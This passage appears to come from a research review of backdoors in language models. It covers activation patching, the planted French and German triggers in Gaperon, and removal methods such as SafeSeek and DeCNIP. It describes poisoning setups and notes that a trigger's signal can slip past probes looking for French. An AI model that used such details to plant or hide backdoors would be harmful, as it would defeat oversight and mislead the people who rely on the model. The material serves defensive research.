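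The proportion is harder to interpret than the damage. The study counts more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model, or one for every 65 parameters. A feed-forward neuron in a model that size has thousands of weights, so the study must also be counting something else, and we cannot compare its proportions with those for filters in image classifiers.

Even a single weight can be critical. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms this earlier finding in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two models with fully open training. Researchers locate such weights by looking for activation spikes. Weight size alone is a poor guide to what a language model depends on. Removing weights chosen only for being among the largest changed perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent and made no measurable difference on two question-answering benchmarks.

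The two studies suggest a simple first test, although neither involves backdoors. A researcher could find the few critical neurons of a benign model, add a backdoor by fine-tuning, and disable the same neurons in the backdoored model. If the model still collapses, those neurons are still key. The test would reveal little about less important units, which a model could replace more easily. It would also make the critical neurons look like hybrid units, because a model that can no longer generate coherent text cannot produce the attacker's answer either.

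### Activation patching

Disabling a unit reveals whether the model needs it. Activation patching is a way to find out whether a unit carries a particular piece of information, such as the presence of a trigger. For a trigger that makes a model switch from English to French, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and store the output of every unit.
2. Run it on the same text with a fake trigger, so that it continues in English. This is the baseline.
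3. Repeat the baseline run, but replace one unit's output with the stored output from the first run.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves towards French, then restore the unit and test the next one.

One measure of the movement is the percentage recovered:

recovery = 100 × (D_patched − D_baseline) / (D_triggered − D_baseline),

where D is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. If D is 5 with the trigger, −1 in the baseline and 2 after patching, the unit recovers 50 per cent of the effect. The reverse replacement, which puts a baseline output into the triggered run, tests whether the switch to French needs the unit.

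A unit with the same activation in both runs has a recovery of zero, even if the model would fail without it. Patching therefore identifies units that carry the difference between two inputs, which may not be the units that general ability depends on.

### Heads shared by a trigger and a language

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied patching to Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during the original training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

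The researchers looked for two sets of heads in each model. To find the trigger heads, they compared English texts containing the real trigger with the same texts containing one of ten fake triggers of equal length. To find the language heads, they compared a French text with its English version, without any trigger. In both cases they patched each head with its average output and measured the change in the log probability of the first token of a French continuation. They did the same for German. For each set, they took the ten heads with the largest effects.

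The Jaccard index between the two lists, the share of all listed heads that are on both, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For lists of ten heads, this means three to six heads in common. In the 8B model, the lists for the French trigger and the French language shared five heads, and those for the German trigger and the German language shared six.

Two random lists of ten heads from 1,024 would share 0.1 heads on average, and three or more only about once in 13,000 draws. Correcting for layers makes little difference here, unlike in VGG-16. Most of the trigger heads in the 8B model are in the top third of its layers, but even if both lists came entirely from that third, they would share only 0.3 heads on average by chance.

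Some overlap was still to be expected because both tests measure how strongly the model predicts the same French word. A head that helps the model write French can score highly in both, regardless of how the model recognises the Latin trigger phrase. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the backdoor produces French through the usual heads, but weaker evidence about how the model recognises the trigger.

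The shared heads are unlikely to be a product of the backdoor. Many of the same heads were active for Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, and in the 8B model the lists for some pairs of languages had eight heads in common. Shared heads also tended to produce similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. For the top shared head in each model, the cosine similarity between the two average outputs was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

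Removing the shared heads gave less consistent results. It raised perplexity on German continuations more than removing random heads did, both with the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models learned several ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it. In the larger models, the French trigger and ordinary French share heads that neither depends on, so those heads would not count as key under a removal test.

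More importantly, the study compares two functions inside one backdoored model rather than comparing a backdoored model with a benign one, so it does not test the key-neuron claim. The language heads might be in the same place as in a benign Gaperon, or training on the poisoned data might have moved them.

### The trigger's route through the model

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model from its first layer to its last. They found three stages:

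- In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the text. No head accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent.
- The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that does not resemble ordinary French.
- In the last layer, the feed-forward neurons turn it into a preference for French tokens. Together they accounted for about 62 per cent of the effect.

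The evidence for the second stage comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained at every layer to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered text as English. A defence that looked for signs of French in those layers would miss the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English, but they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in most of those layers. The geometric claim therefore has weaker support than the finding that the probes misclassify triggered text.

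The first two stages suggest that a backdoor can have its own pathway, even if that pathway ends in components that ordinary language also uses. The early heads had almost no effect when the researchers scrambled the trigger's nine tokens, so their contribution depends on the trigger's particular words. The order of the three words matters much less. The trigger worked at least 96 per cent of the time in every order except the complete reverse, where it worked 70 per cent of the time. But the researchers did not test whether ordinary text also needs the early heads.

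Corrupting the last position at any single layer removed about 95 per cent or more of the trigger's effect. This is limited evidence, because the model predicts its next token from that position, and the corruption could also turn its output into nonsense.

The two Gaperon studies disagree on where the important attention heads are. In the first study, the top shared head in the 8B model is in layer 27, but the second reports no constructive contribution from any single component between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unstable one in the attention of layer 17. The choice of baseline may explain part of the difference. The first study used fake triggers, while the second mostly replaced the trigger with random noise, which made the model write garbled text in six of ten test cases. When Kulumba and colleagues used common English words instead, the recovery from patching layer 3 rose from 1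 to 47 per cent, but the results for layers 7, 15 and 31 hardly changed.

### Switching off a backdoor

Other researchers have removed backdoors from language models with little loss of general ability. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests after a made-up phrase. A second made it answer harmful requests containing the letters "cf", and a third made it misclassify news written in a poetic style.

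To find the neurons involved, they gave each neuron a mask value and adjusted these values by gradient descent on 100 examples. The model rounds every value to 0 or 1 when it runs, but the gradient calculation ignores the rounding, which has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. They trained two masks together, the first to keep as much of the model as possible while making it answer normally with or without the trigger, and the second to keep as little as possible while still producing the attacker's response. They also added a penalty for neurons that both masks kept.

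The table compares the complete backdoored model with the part that the first mask kept. Attack success is for the same kind of data as in the fine-tuning:

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed (%) | Attack success before → after (%) | GSM8K before → after (%) | MMLU before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 72.5 → 72.0 | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama, harmful answers | 0.13 | 90.6 → 5.5 | 72.6 → 70.9 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
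| Llama, wrong labels | 0.14 | 100.0 → 15.2 | 73.8 → 73.3 | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 → 1.2 | 80.3 → 86.3 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.13 | 85.6 → 6.3 | 86.1 → 82.8 | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen, wrong labels | 0.08 | 100.0 → 10.9 | 88.9 → 86.5 | 77.2 → 76.3 |

Most of the losses in general ability are small, though the fall of 3.3 points on MMLU is much larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. Yu and colleagues count every output of a weight matrix as a neuron, which gives Llama about 1.4 million neurons, so even 0.42 per cent of them is nearly 6,000.

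The choice of neurons matters far more than their number. Masks trained without rounding removed only 0.10 per cent of Llama's neurons, but accuracy fell from 72.5 to 0 per cent on GSM8K and from 68.8 to 25.9 per cent on MMLU, about the level of guessing among four answers. Attack success also fell to zero, because the model no longer worked. Unrounded masks can also weaken neurons without removing them, so the 0.10 per cent may understate how much they changed the model.

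Yu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor's circuit is separate from the neurons that serve general ability, but their overlap figures do not support this. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the second mask keeps 1.7 per cent of all neurons, and these are enough to carry out the attack. The neurons that both masks keep also make up 1.70 per cent of the total, so nearly every neuron in the backdoor circuit is also in the part of the model that answers normally. The overlap is a small share of the whole model only because the circuit is small.

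Most of the 0.42 per cent of neurons whose removal stops the attack are therefore not in the circuit that can carry it out. This is possible because one mask leaves the network nearly complete, while the other removes more than 98 per cent of its neurons, and what remains may produce the attacker's response in a different way. The removal results are still good evidence that a defender can disable a backdoor without destroying general ability, but they do not show that the backdoor uses only neurons the model could do without.

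### Damping neurons that react to the trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, chose neurons by their reaction to the trigger. The backdoors in their study make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Their method, DeCNIP, has four steps:

1. Search for a short string of tokens that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to ordinary ones. The defender does not need to know the attacker's trigger.
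2. Measure each feed-forward neuron's average output on harmful requests with this string, and compare it with the average on ordinary requests and harmful requests without it.
3. Mark the neurons whose output rises sharply or, in some parts of the layer, changes sign. The researchers call these backdoor critical neurons.
4. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by a small damping factor.

The tests covered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four ways of planting a backdoor, two of which edit the weights directly. The method damped between 0.04 and 0.13 per cent of the neurons. Average attack success fell from 65 to about 3 per cent, and was similarly low with the attackers' own triggers. On Llama-2-70B, a much larger model, attack success fell from 57 to 7 per cent.

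The models kept about 97 per cent of their general performance. In Llama-2-7B, the average MT-Bench score went from 6.38 to 6.19, while attack success fell from 82 to 9 per cent. A general pruning method lowered the score to 4.98 and left attack success at 21 per cent.

The damping factor matters for judging whether these neurons serve only the backdoor. With a factor of 0.1, the models worked almost normally and attack success stayed low, but attack success rose significantly at higher factors. When Li and colleagues reduced the factor to a very low value, HumanEval, MT-Bench and a third score for everyday instructions all fell sharply. As a group, the neurons therefore behave like a hybrid unit, though ordinary tasks need less of their output than the backdoor does.

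The definition also allows for this, because it selects neurons that react to the trigger, whether or not ordinary tasks use them. A harmless neuron that is active whenever the model complies with a request could qualify. Li and colleagues report that in the last layers, harmful requests with the trigger produce activations closer to those of ordinary requests than to those of harmful requests without it. The backdoor seems to work by routing harmful requests through the path for ordinary ones, a form of reuse much like the French trigger's use of French heads.

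### Reuse and separability

A backdoor can reuse a model's ordinary units and still be easy to remove if the reuse and the removal involve different stages of the computation. Suppose that some units detect the trigger and pass a signal to heads that normally select French. Disabling the detecting units would stop the attack and leave ordinary French intact. Patching the late heads would then show the reuse, while a search for the easiest way to remove the backdoor would find the detecting units. The route that Kulumba and colleagues traced fits this explanation, although nobody has tested whether removing its early heads would leave Gaperon's other abilities unharmed.

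The studies also differ in ways that could affect the results:

- **The attacker's goal.** Gaperon has to write fluent French after the trigger, so sharing heads with ordinary French saves it from learning the language twice. A fixed refusal or a wrong label requires much less, and may need fewer shared units.
- **When the backdoor was added.** Gaperon learned its triggers and languages together from the start of training. The SafeSeek backdoors came from eight passes through 1,000 examples after training, which may have produced a smaller and more removable change.
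- **The size of the units.** A head with a million weights can contain both trigger and language functions that would be separate at the level of neurons.

Unit size is probably not the whole explanation, because removing whole heads can also remove a backdoor. When Yu and colleagues removed 3.6 per cent of Llama's heads (about 37) instead of neurons, the success rate of the refusal attack fell from 100 to 6.6 per cent, while MMLU fell by only 0.7 points.

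We cannot separate the effects of goal and timing, because no experiment here changes one while holding the other fixed. A useful experiment would be to plant the same language-switching trigger in two versions of a model like Gaperon, in one during the original training and in the other by fine-tuning, and then use both patching and removal on each.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to identify the key units of a benign language model and check how many remain key in a backdoored version. The closest is a 2025 study in which, according to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found differences in attention in the later layers. These differences do not establish which attention heads the models' scores depend on.

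Lasnier and colleagues avoided such a comparison because it mixes the trigger's circuit with other changes that poisoning causes. The key-neuron claim also concerns those other changes. Adding a control model that receives the same amount of harmless training would separate them.

The SafeSeek setup would need few changes. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of Llama on the 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, and a second copy on the same examples with normal answers in place of the attacker's. The researcher would then disable each of the 1,024 heads in turn in the parent and both copies, and record the effect on several tasks. If the parent shares about as many key heads with the poisoned copy as with the harmless one, the backdoor has not displaced them.

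Benchmark scores are too coarse for ranking the heads. GSM8K results in the SafeSeek study have an uncertainty of about 2 points, which could hide the effect of a single head. The probability that the model assigns to correct answers is more sensitive, so the researcher can use it to rank the heads, then disable the highest-ranked ones together and check the benchmark scores.
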